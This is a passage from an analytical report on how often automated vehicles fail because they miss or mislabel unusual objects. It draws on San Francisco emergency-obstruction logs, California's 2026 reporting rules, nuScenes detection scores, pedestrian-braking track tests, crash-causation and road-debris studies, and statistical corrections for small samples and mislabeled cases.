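The most serious allegation in the fire department's log concerns an incident on August 14, 2023, when an ambulance crew treating a critically injured pedestrian found two stopped Cruise vehicles blocking the open lanes. The ambulance got out after police moved one of their own cars. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital, and the crew wrote that the delay had contributed to the poor outcome. The department was still trying to establish how long the delay had lasted, so the reports are good evidence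 of an obstruction but can't show whether it affected the patient's survival.

Operators present stopping as the cautious choice, and often it is. A car that is unsure whether an intersection is clear should wait. A human driver might also have stopped in some of the cases in the log, such as those on streets too narrow for a car and a fire engine to pass each other. But a human would usually have backed up, or at least understood a firefighter's request to do so.

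The operators' argument doesn't cover the cars that drove over hoses, through tape or toward people directing traffic, and it doesn't show that stopping is safe everywhere. On January 24, 2023, a Cruise vehicle stopped on top of a hose while a crew was putting out a fire, and it didn't move until five minutes after an officer reached the company. Four times that year, a robotaxi stopped in front of a station that a crew was trying to leave.

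Which side is right matters little when counting failures. A car that stops safely but can't continue has still failed to do the whole driving task, even if stopping was its best remaining option. How much weight to give that failure relative to a crash is a separate question.

### California's 2026 rules and the missing figures

California's new rules address many of the delays in the 2023 log. The California DMV now requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give the crews access to manual controls. Local officials can also close an area to automated vehicles electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. A 2024 state law that the rules implement also requires a dedicated emergency telephone line, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle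 Regulations* (2026).

These measures could reduce interference without improving recognition. For example, an electronic closure keeps cars away from a fire hose whether or not their software can detect the hose. Fewer stalls at emergency scenes therefore wouldn't show that robotaxis had become better at recognizing rare objects.

Until recently, regulators collected little information about stalls. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV learned of them only from social media and news reports. The CPUC first required detailed reports of "stoppage events", in which a car stays stopped when it should be moving, in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2023 two members of Congress asked NHTSA to collect similar data (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo to turn over safety data*, 2023), but NHTSA's order still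 covers only crashes.

The reports that replaced the California DMV's disengagement reports include a count of "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports for driverless testing began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports for commercial service were due by September 30. The DMV doesn't appear to have published any figures by early December.

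The figures may not reveal much about causes when they appear. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the time, place and length of the stop, the attempts to move the car and how it was eventually moved. Companies also mark whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an active emergency, stopped on rail tracks, or stalled near others from the same fleet. The form has no field for the cause or for any object involved, so those details will be available only if a company includes them in the narrative.

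The DMV requires hard-braking reports to include the type of object that the software perceived as the reason to brake. But companies have to file those reports only for vehicles they are testing, so the reports don't cover Waymo's commercial service.

The definition of an immobilization may also exclude many stalls. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's confirmation and then drives on by itself doesn't seem to qualify. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips after the December outage, so a similar event might add little to the official count. However, the form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of moving an immobilized car, which makes this interpretation less certain.

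Any future count will also need a measure of exposure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. At that volume, even one stall per 10,000 rides would mean about 150 stalls a month.

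## Test-track, dataset and simulation evidence on missed objects

Crash reports, recalls and stall logs leave out the encounters that went well, so they can't give a failure rate per encounter. Controlled tests can estimate that rate because researchers choose the object and count successes as well as failures. These tests don't measure how often vehicles encounter such objects on the road.

### Detection scores for common and uncommon objects

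In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023), Ma, Peri and colleagues tested how well detectors find 18 object classes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset with lidar and camera data. The standard nuScenes benchmark ignores some rare classes and merges others, such as children and police officers, into a pedestrian class made up mostly of ordinary adults. A later revision adds detectors published in 2026.

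The study scores each class by average precision. A detector gives every detection a confidence value, and the user ignores detections below some threshold. Precision is the fraction of the remaining detections that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the threshold finds more objects but usually adds false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. In this study, a detection is correct if it has the right class and its center is within a set distance of the object's true center. The researchers averaged the results for four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 meters.

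| Class group | Labeled examples per class | Best method in the study | CCF, a 2026 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | More than 50,000 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Medium | 5,000 to 50,000 | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Rare | Fewer than 5,000 | 29.2 | 9.2 |

The researchers' own method, which combines a lidar detector with a separate camera detector, performed best. It scored 89.2 on adults, 88.5 on cars and 82.3 on traffic cones. Among the rare classes, it scored 45.4 on strollers, 32.1 on children, 28.0 on emergency vehicles, 16.1 on police officers and 11.4 on debris. The gap between adults and children was wider beyond 30 meters, where the method scored 63.9 on adults and 1.5 on children.

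These scores depend heavily on the training data. One lidar detector scored 3.5 on the rare classes in nuScenes and 30.2 on those in another dataset, Argoverse 2, probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each class. A robotaxi company with far more data could presumably score higher, so the scores are more useful for comparing classes than for judging any company's software.

Averages for whole classes also hide errors on rare objects within a class. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) reports that even the best detectors of the time made naive mistakes on vehicles with irregular shapes. A detector's high score for "car" may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects an overturned car.

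### Why a detection score is not a crash probability

Average precision falls when a detector misses objects, raises false alarms or applies the wrong label, so a score of 11.4 doesn't mean that the detector misses 89 percent of debris. A detector that finds nine out of ten strollers but labels 30 shopping carts as strollers would get a poor score.

Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often mislabeled rare objects as similar, more common ones, such as an emergency vehicle as a car or a police officer as an ordinary adult. Wrong labels matter less if the car brakes anyway. A robotaxi that brakes for an "adult" won't hit the police officer, though it may fail to respond to the officer's hand signals.

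One experiment suggests that locating rare objects is a smaller problem than labeling them and separating them from false alarms. It replaced the camera detector's output with perfect image boxes and labels, but left the lidar detector to find the objects in three dimensions. The score for rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6, so the lidar detector must have located most of the rare objects.

When the researchers ignored class labels, the same lidar detector found about 89 percent of all objects. That figure is weaker evidence about debris, because the study groups debris with traffic barriers and cones, which are far more numerous. Reaching that rate also requires accepting low-confidence detections, many of them false. A car that braked for every detection would often stop unnecessarily, so developers have to set a confidence threshold, and rare objects tend to receive lower confidence values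 than common ones.

The scores also measure each frame separately, whereas an approaching car gets many chances to detect the same object. Suppose a detector finds an object in 30 percent of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing it in ten straight frames would be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. In practice, whatever causes a miss in one frame is usually still present in the next, so the true probability is somewhere between 3 and 70 percent.

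### Track tests with pedestrian dummies

Track tests measure whether a car stops, which is closer to what matters. The tests below cover automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature that brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. It is much simpler than an ADS, and the results don't apply directly to robotaxis.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs at night. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting, for 26 conditions in all, with up to three runs in each.

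The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average reduction in speed for each condition. With low beams, the Honda and Mazda slowed as follows:

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, no street lighting | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no street lighting | Mazda, 20 lux |
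|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The recommended lighting for a crosswalk is 20 lux.) The Subaru stopped completely in every run but one.

The failures with black and white clothing are close to misses of ordinary objects, because pedestrians often cross dark streets. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness. The failures with reflective strips are harder to classify. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips made the dummy look like separate segments instead of a person. If so, the dummy was a familiar object with an unusual appearance. They also note that road workers normally wear such strips on bright fluorescent clothing, not on black.

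AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of four sedans at the same speed, with five runs per car in each condition. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. Earlier versions of the same four models failed in all 16 runs in 2019.

When the dummy wore fluorescent, reflective work clothing at night, the total was almost the same, at 13 successes out of 20, but results differed widely between cars. The Honda Accord dropped from two successes to none and never reacted to the reflective clothing. The Chevrolet Malibu improved from one success to three, and the Tesla Model 3 from four to five. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both outfits.

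AAA's data on individual runs also give some idea of why the cars failed. Of the eight nighttime collisions with a dummy in ordinary clothing, three happened without any warning or braking. In the other five, the car warned the driver and braked. Four of those warnings came roughly a second or less before the predicted impact, which suggests late detection. In the fifth collision, the Tesla warned its driver about 25 meters from the dummy but didn't brake until it was less than 4 meters away, so the problem was late braking.

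In the five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes, and it hit the dummy twice.

These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving, because the cars approached on a collision course every time, the drivers never braked, and the conditions were deliberately difficult. Kidd and Spivey also ended a condition early if a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly almost stopped, so their overall collision rate partly reflects how many runs each condition received. Still, the tests show that production cars can fail on even ordinary hazards, and that the failure rate varies greatly between models.

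### Simulated errors in an object's position

A system can also detect an object but misjudge where it is. In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, Galloway (2023) estimated how much such errors affect crashes between two cars.

Galloway first measured the errors of a commercial perception system on a test track. A Lincoln sedan with cameras and radar stood still while another car drove through five common crash scenarios, three times each. The system's median position error was about half a meter when the other car was ahead and 4.6 meters when it crossed from the side. The largest errors tended to occur when the system failed to combine its radar and camera data. Median speed errors were close to zero.

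The thesis then reports 2,100 simulated emergencies. These covered every combination of seven crash configurations, three starting distances and 50 braking and steering manoeuvres, with each combination run once with perfect detection and once with the measured errors. The errors made little difference to how often the cars collided or how fast they were going, but they changed the angle of impact. This changed the estimated probability of a serious or fatal injury in the automated car by up to 6.2 percentage points. In some configurations, injury risk was higher with perfect detection because the simulated impact was closer to head-on.

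These results don't show that missed objects are harmless, because in every simulation the automated car had already detected the other car. It began to brake or steer at the same moment with or without errors, so an error couldn't delay its reaction. Galloway had also discarded detections that the system didn't label as a vehicle, along with those too far from the car's true position. The simulations also started with the cars too close together for braking alone to prevent a collision. The thesis is useful evidence about moderate position errors, but it leaves out the kind of recognition failure most relevant to this report.

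### When driving-policy failures dominate

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models perception and planning together. Its "driving policy" includes planning and any safety monitor that checks it. A simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is going faster than 15 meters per second, and faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used data on human driving to estimate how often the car changes state.

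When a hazard appears, the perception system either detects it immediately or misses it for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state. The driving policy can then fail, and the hazard can turn into an accident.

When the vehicle had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard but responded perfectly to those it detected in time, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1 percent. With perfect perception and a driving policy failure rate of 10^-5, it was 1.2 percent. The paper reports a difference of two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 12. The two assumed failure rates also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a probability per hazard and the second is a rate over time.

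When the researchers combined both kinds of failure, the accident probability depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after timely detection. A simplified formula shows why:

accident rate during hazards ≈ (1 − q) × a + q × b

Here q is the probability of overlooking a hazard, a is the accident rate after timely detection, and b is the rate after late detection. Policy failures after timely detection cause most accidents when a is much larger than q × b. In the combined simulations, q was at most 1 in 10,000, and q × b never exceeded about 1 percent of a. The result therefore follows largely from the values the researchers chose.

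The model also assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard it overlooked and that no accident can happen before it does. Both assumptions limit the effect of perception failures. They may suit the model's typical hazard, a braking car ahead, but a car that never detects a mattress cannot respond to it.

The model doesn't distinguish rare objects from common ones. But if software overlooked one rare object in ten, and late detection made an accident 1,000 times as likely as timely detection (the highest ratio in the combined simulations), q × b would be 100 times a. Nearly all accidents involving rare objects would then begin with a recognition failure, though planning failures could still cause most of the system's accidents overall.

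### How exposure changes the share

The nuScenes scores can provide a rough failure ratio for estimating rare objects' share of all failures. The best method fell 19.3 points short of a perfect score on common classes and 70.8 points short on rare ones, a ratio of 3.7. The shortfall for debris was 7.7 times the shortfall for cars. Treating these as ratios of failure rates is a large assumption, for the reasons above.

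Suppose again that a system has one recognition failure in a million encounters with ordinary objects, and two prediction or planning failures over the same distance. Rare objects' share of all failures would then be:

| Rare encounters per million ordinary ones | Failure ratio 3.7 | Failure ratio 7.7 | Failure ratio 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
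| 100,000 | 11% | 20% | 77% |

With the failure ratio between rare and common classes fixed at the measured 3.7, rare objects' share of failures can be 0.1 percent or 11 percent, depending only on how often vehicles encounter them. A higher ratio also raises the share, but the difference between the two measured ratios only about doubles it, while a plausible range of exposures changes it almost a hundredfold.

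Label counts in driving datasets are a rough substitute for encounters per mile. In nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the least common, and in Argoverse 2 the ratio is 2,500. The six rare classes in nuScenes have fewer than 30,000 labels together and the five common classes have more than 250,000, so there are at most about 12 rare labels for every 100 common ones. With the ratio of 3.7, that would put rare objects' share at no more than 13 percent.

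That limit could be too high or too low. The same object is counted again in each labeled frame, so a parked stroller can add many labels during a single encounter. Most labeled objects are never in the car's path. Objects outside the 18 classes aren't counted, although they may be the ones that software handles worst. Waymo's collection of long-tail scenes doesn't provide the missing rate either, because it isn't limited to unusual objects.

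A robotaxi company could estimate encounters per mile from its own driving logs. It would need people, or a separate and more accurate detector, to check the recordings, because a count based on the car's own detections would omit every object the software missed.

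## How often human drivers crash from recognition errors or unusual objects

Crash causation studies estimate that human drivers failed to recognize a hazard in time in roughly 40 to 55 percent of crashes, depending on how the studies assign causes. Studies of road debris estimate that an unusual object was involved in about 1 percent of crashes. Neither kind of study counts crashes in which a driver failed to recognize an unusual object, which would be the direct human counterpart of the automated driving failures in this report.

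### Three studies of why drivers crash

*Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) describes how researchers at Indiana University investigated crashes in the surrounding county in the 1970s at three levels of detail. The first level was police reports and other background data. For the second, technicians went straight to the scene of 2,258 crashes, interviewed drivers and measured skid marks. For the third, a team that included a psychologist or sociologist, an automotive engineer and a reconstruction specialist studied 420 of those crashes in depth.

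The team applied the counterfactual test and rated each cause as certain (comparable to 95 percent confidence), probable (80 percent) or possible. Recognition errors were certain causes of 41 percent of the crashes and at least probable causes of 56 percent. Decision errors, such as speeding, were certain causes of 29 percent and at least probable causes of 52 percent. Some crashes count in both categories because a crash could have several causes.

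NHTSA's *Synthesis Report* (1995) allowed only one dominant cause per crash. An analyst examined 1,183 crash files, most of them from 1991 to 1993, and could assign causes in 687. Recognition errors accounted for 44 percent and decision errors for 23 percent. Khan and colleagues report that drunk, drowsy or ill drivers accounted for about another 14 percent.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. NHTSA weighted the crash files to match the national mix of crash severity, so one driver who fell ill accounted for nearly 10 percent of the weighted rear-end sample. The crash types it studied made up 71 percent of US crashes in 1993, but none of them covers a car driving forward into an animal or an object on the road, so the 44 percent figure is almost no help in estimating how often rare objects cause crashes.

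The third study, the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, is the largest. Its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between July 2005 and December 2007. They included only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that led to an ambulance call and the towing of a light vehicle, so minor scrapes are missing. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018) reports that the "critical reason" was a driver's error in 94 percent of crashes. Recognition errors made up 41 percent of those driver errors and decision errors 33 percent, or 39 and 31 percent of all crashes in the survey.

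### What a critical reason is

NHTSA defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It is often the last failure in a chain, and the researchers normally assigned one per crash. The agency warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault.

Suppose a truck driver parks around a bend at dusk with the lights off, and another driver, glancing at the radio, runs into the truck. The glance is the last failure before the crash, so the critical reason would be a recognition error. The truck driver may still be mostly at fault, and the crash would not have happened without the unlit truck. Even NHTSA has blurred the distinction between a critical reason and a cause, telling Congress in a report on phone use that 94 percent of crashes "are due to human error".

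The definition also obscures the role of unusual objects. If a driver looks up from a phone too late to avoid a mattress, the critical reason is distraction, and the mattress doesn't appear in the summary. The only environmental category that mentions debris is "slick roads", which combines loose debris with ice and accounts for about 1 percent of the crashes.

### The same crashes sorted by machine functions

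The survey's "decision errors" include false assumptions about what others will do and misjudged gaps in traffic. In an automated vehicle, most of these would count as prediction errors. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) re-sorted the survey's crashes into categories much closer to the functions of driving software. A crash could have factors in several categories.

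They found that 23 percent of crashes involved only sensing and perceiving errors, and another 10 percent involved an incapacitated driver. Planning and deciding factors appeared in 41 percent of crashes, execution factors in 23 percent and predicting factors in 17 percent. The figure for sensing and perceiving errors alone is much lower than the survey's 39 percent for recognition errors, probably because many drivers who noticed a hazard late had also been speeding or then swerved badly.

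| Study | Crashes | Causes per crash | Recognition or sensing | Decision or planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat and colleagues, certain causes | 420 | Several | 41% | 29% |
| Treat and colleagues, certain or probable causes | 420 | Several | 56% | 52% |
| NHTSA's 1995 synthesis | 687 | One | 44% | 23% |
| National survey, critical reasons | 5,470 | One | 39% | 31% |
| Mueller and colleagues | More than 5,000 | Several | 23%, with no other factor | 41% |

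Mueller and colleagues assumed that automated vehicles would prevent every crash caused only by sensing errors or incapacitation. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that this would require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. The assumption fails when software drives a vehicle into a hanging cable. The 23 percent is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of human crashes that better perception could prevent, excluding any recognition errors that automated vehicles would add. Khan and colleagues expect automated vehicles to make some of the same types of errors as people, as well as new ones.

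### What in-car video adds

After a crash, drivers may not remember what they were doing or may have reasons not to say. Naturalistic driving studies avoid this problem by recording ordinary trips with cameras in the car. In the best known, the 100-Car study, nearly 80 percent of crashes and 65 percent of near-crashes involved driver inattention within the three seconds before the event, according to FindLaw.

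That is about twice the share in the causation studies, but it shows only that inattention was present, while the Indiana team had to judge whether the crash would have happened without it. Drivers also often look away without crashing. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, accounted for this by comparing the events with normal driving. They found that glances away from the road totaling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. If the risk exactly doubled, half of the events that followed such glances would have happened anyway.

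The 100-Car figure also includes drowsiness, whereas the national survey put sleep in a separate category.

### How old the data are

The 2005–2007 survey appears to be the most recent national study that sent researchers to crash scenes to determine causes. According to NHTSA, the previous on-scene study was nearly 30 years earlier. The National Safety Council's *Undercounted is Underinvested* calls for new research on crash causes, partly because police reports are a poor source of information on electronic distraction and driver-assistance technology.

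Newer figures rely on what police record. One NHTSA count found that 639 pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles died in distraction-affected crashes in 2024. Distraction is only one kind of recognition error, so these counts can't update the 39 percent figure. Since the survey, the spread of smartphones may have raised the true share, while automatic emergency braking may have lowered it.

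### What drivers fail to see

Human recognition errors mostly involve ordinary traffic. The most frequent specific cause in the Indiana study was "improper lookout", which means failing to look properly, for example before crossing a junction. It was at least a probable cause in 23 percent of the crashes investigated in depth. Inattention was a cause in 15 percent, most often because the driver didn't notice traffic stopping or slowing ahead. Internal distraction was a cause in 9 percent, most often a conversation with a passenger.

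Treat and colleagues then examined a sample of these crashes more closely. Of 46 drivers with an improper lookout, 19 had looked in the right direction but failed to see the other car, 19 hadn't looked, and 8 weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters of these drivers crashed at intersections. Nothing blocked the driver's view in 28 of the 46 cases, and 37 of the 46 drivers had finished scanning before the collision.

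The 19 drivers who looked but saw nothing are the closest human parallel to a missed detection by a machine. Applying their share to the 23 percent gives a rough estimate of 10 percent of all crashes, or 14 percent if the 8 uncertain drivers had also looked. These drivers missed another vehicle, so the same error in an automated vehicle would be a failure to detect an ordinary object.

The in-depth team rarely listed unusual objects as a cause of crashes. It listed an animal in the road as at least a probable cause in three crashes (0.7 percent) and an object in the road in one (0.2 percent). Even if the driver failed to recognize the hazard in all four, those crashes would make up less than 2 percent of the roughly 235 with a recognition error. But the team had no category for familiar things with an unusual appearance, so this count would miss an oddly shaped vehicle.

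An automated vehicle has nearly the opposite weakness. Its sensors keep scanning after the car has entered the intersection, without lapses in attention. But its software may have no suitable label for a strange object, even when the image is clear, or may discard the detection because its confidence is too low. A person who looks at a sofa on a freeway will usually know at once to avoid it, even if they have never seen one there before.

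The human categories therefore match the machine ones unevenly. These pairings are judgments:

| Human error | Closest failure of an automated vehicle | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted, or didn't look | Blocked or faulty sensor | Poor |
| Looked but didn't see | Missed or late detection of an ordinary object | Same result, different mechanism |
| View obstructed | Object hidden from the sensors | Good |
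| False assumption about another road user | Prediction error | Good |
| Speeding or illegal maneuver | Planning error | Partial, because drivers often do it on purpose |
| Asleep, drunk or ill | Hardware or software fault | Poor |
| Looked, but didn't know what the object was | Wrong or missing label for a rare object | Good, but the human studies don't count it |

### Crashes with debris and other loose objects

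The best figures on unusual objects come from *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the US motoring organization AAA. It estimates that debris was a factor in 53,287 police-reported crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year from 2018 to 2023. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 47,000 to 59,000 crashes, 4,800 to 6,100 injuries and 55 to 89 deaths.

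National databases don't identify debris, so the researchers estimated its role. They read 901 police reports from Michigan on crashes that might have involved debris, such as a collision with a "non-fixed object" or a crash after swerving around something. After weighting, debris played a part in about 72 percent of these crashes. They then applied the Michigan percentages to similar crashes nationwide, which assumes that Michigan is typical.

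Khan and colleagues' figures imply about 5.6 million police-reported crashes a year involving a light vehicle between 2011 and 2015. Debris is a factor in about 0.9 percent of that total. The debris figures and the crash total don't cover the same years, but the total would have to change a great deal to move the share far from 1 percent. Debris accounts for less than 0.3 percent of deaths.

| Type of debris crash | Crashes a year | Deaths a year |
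|---|---|---|
| Object fell from or was set in motion by another vehicle | 23,284 | 17 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 20 |
| Driver avoided an object and then crashed | 5,764 | 35 |

Most of these crashes probably weren't failures to recognize something. When a ladder comes off the truck in front, the driver may see it but have no time to react. Crashes in which the driver swerved account for nearly half of the deaths, and those drivers had noticed the object, though some may have noticed it late. Failures to recognize debris should be most common among the crashes in the middle row, which make up about 0.4 percent of all police-reported crashes. Some of those drivers will also have seen the object and been unable to avoid it.

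The objects were fairly predictable. Vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tires, made up 29 percent, and cargo such as sofas, mattresses and kayaks made up 19 percent. In another 21 percent of cases, the police report didn't identify the debris.

In the same national data, a vehicle struck or was struck by a non-fixed object in about 62,500 crashes a year, or 1.1 percent of the total. This wider count includes some crashes that turned out on review not to involve debris.

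Older estimates of deaths are higher. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites a federal report that put debris-related deaths at about 440 in 2010. Tefft's *Safety Impacts of Road Debris* gives annual figures from the foundation's earlier study, which covered 2011 to 2014, of up to 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths. The foundation warns against reading the difference between its two studies as a trend. The earlier study relied on 132 investigations and applied a single percentage to crashes of every severity, while the newer one found that debris was less often confirmed in severe crashes.

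The foundation left live animals out of all its 2025 figures, although it counted dead ones as debris. The Indiana share of 0.7 percent is a weak substitute because it is based on three crashes. For much of that study, the researchers also worked only from late morning to 10:30 p.m., and so missed the early hours when deer are often on the road. Live animals could therefore add considerably to the 1 percent for debris.

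### Which comparisons with automated vehicles are fair

In the federal reports, automated vehicles ran into debris in 25 of 1,305 crashes, or 1.9 percent. Human drivers hit debris, or debris hit them, in about 0.8 percent of police-reported crashes. The two figures count different kinds of crash, so they don't show that automated vehicles have twice the problem with debris.

The federal reports include contacts that no driver would report to the police. Debris is relatively more common in minor crashes, so a lower reporting threshold raises its share. Video studies show how much the threshold matters. *Crashing Left vs. Right* uses data from a large naturalistic study that counted any contact as a crash, as well as any departure from the road, even by one tire. The study recorded 1,465 crashes among 3,545 participants. Sorting such crashes by object would give a much better comparison for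 the federal reports than police data do.

Road type has the opposite effect. In its earlier study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to occur on Interstate highways. Robotaxis have driven mostly on city streets, where a human driver would also meet less debris. The Indiana study also excluded freeway collisions, according to NHTSA's 1995 synthesis. It recorded only one crash with an object in the road, which may reflect conditions on county roads more than driver behavior.

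A fair debris comparison would use crash rates per mile on the same roads, at the same severity, and with the foundation's definition applied to both groups. If Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, police-reported debris crashes happen about once every 56 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about five such crashes over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, and probably fewer on city streets.

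Shares alone could mislead, because the share of crashes involving debris can rise even when the number per mile stays the same. If automated vehicles avoided the third of crashes that Mueller and colleagues considered preventable, but had as many debris crashes per mile as people do, debris crashes would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 percent of the total.

The 39 percent for human recognition errors is not comparable to the 17 percent for perception in California's disengagement reports, because the first is a share of fairly serious crashes and the second is a share of mostly harmless takeovers. Comparing the 39 percent with a share of all crashes involving automated vehicles would also be misleading, because the survey assigns the critical reason to whichever driver made the last error, and in most robotaxi crashes that driver is in the other car. The comparable group is the crashes in which the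 automated vehicle was the primary contributor, which the insurance institute judged to be 52 of 736. Nobody has published a breakdown of those 52 by software function.

The evidence for recognition failures differs between human drivers and automated vehicles. The Indiana investigators depended on drivers who agreed to an interview, and they suspected that drunk drivers were less willing to take part. Some drivers couldn't say whether they had looked. Software data as detailed as the Tempe crash data make it easier to establish a recognition failure by an automated vehicle than by a person, but usually only the company whose vehicle crashed has such data.

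## How small samples and uncertain labels limit any estimate

If an engineer with full access to a company's logs studied 100 failures and found that five began with an unrecognized rare object, the true share could still be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent because of sampling error alone. Wrong labels, hazards that no vehicle has encountered yet, and companies' choices about where to drive add more uncertainty.

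### How many failures a study needs

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true share in at least 95 percent of repeated samples. These are the exact intervals for an observed share of 5 percent:

| Rare-object cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 20 failures | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 of 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 20 of 400 | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

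A study that aims to tell a true share of 5 percent from one of 10 percent needs a few hundred failures. The usual formula is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share the study is meant to rule out and p₁ is the true share. The constants set a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Ruling out 10 percent when the truth is 5 percent takes about 240 failures, and ruling out 5 percent when the truth is 10 percent takes about 185. Comparing two companies with those shares takes about 435 failures from each.

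The published counts are smaller. The insurance institute judged the automated vehicle to be the primary contributor in 52 crashes. If three of those had begun with an unrecognized rare object, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from 1.2 to 15.9 percent. For the loose count of recalls, four of 17, the interval would run from 7 to 50 percent even if the recalls were a random sample.

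The true rate can also be above zero when a small sample contains no cases. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California crashes to disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019. None of the 41 disengagements that preceded a crash had a perception, hardware or software problem as its recorded cause. With a sample of 41, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share with such a cause extends from zero to 8.6 percent.

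All these figures assume that the failures are independent. If 100 failures came in groups of five, each group from one software release on one stretch of road, and failures within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 failures would carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

### Correcting for wrong labels

A larger sample doesn't help if the people or programs sorting the failures make systematic mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the fraction of true rare-object failures that the coder labels as such. Specificity is the fraction of all other failures that the coder correctly leaves out. The observed share then mixes correct labels with false ones:

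observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a coder attributes 10 percent of failures to rare or unrecognized objects, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7 percent. In 1,000 failures, that means about 77 real cases. The coder finds 54 of them and wrongly adds 46 of the other 923, so almost half of the 100 labeled cases are wrong.

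The result depends heavily on specificity, because the other failures are so much more numerous. For the same observed 10 percent:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.50 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 11.1% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 18.4% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false labels alone could produce the whole 10 percent. If the observed share is lower than the false-label rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a language model's judgments about scientific reviews, sets negative estimates to zero.

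The correction requires a lot of checking. In the same paper, researchers measured specificity on 94 known negatives, of which the model got 91 right. That result is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. With the paper's sensitivity of 0.87, an observed share of 10 percent could then mean a true share anywhere from 1 to 11 percent. A similar check for driving failures would need a set of cases whose causes are known from software logs, and no company has published such a set.

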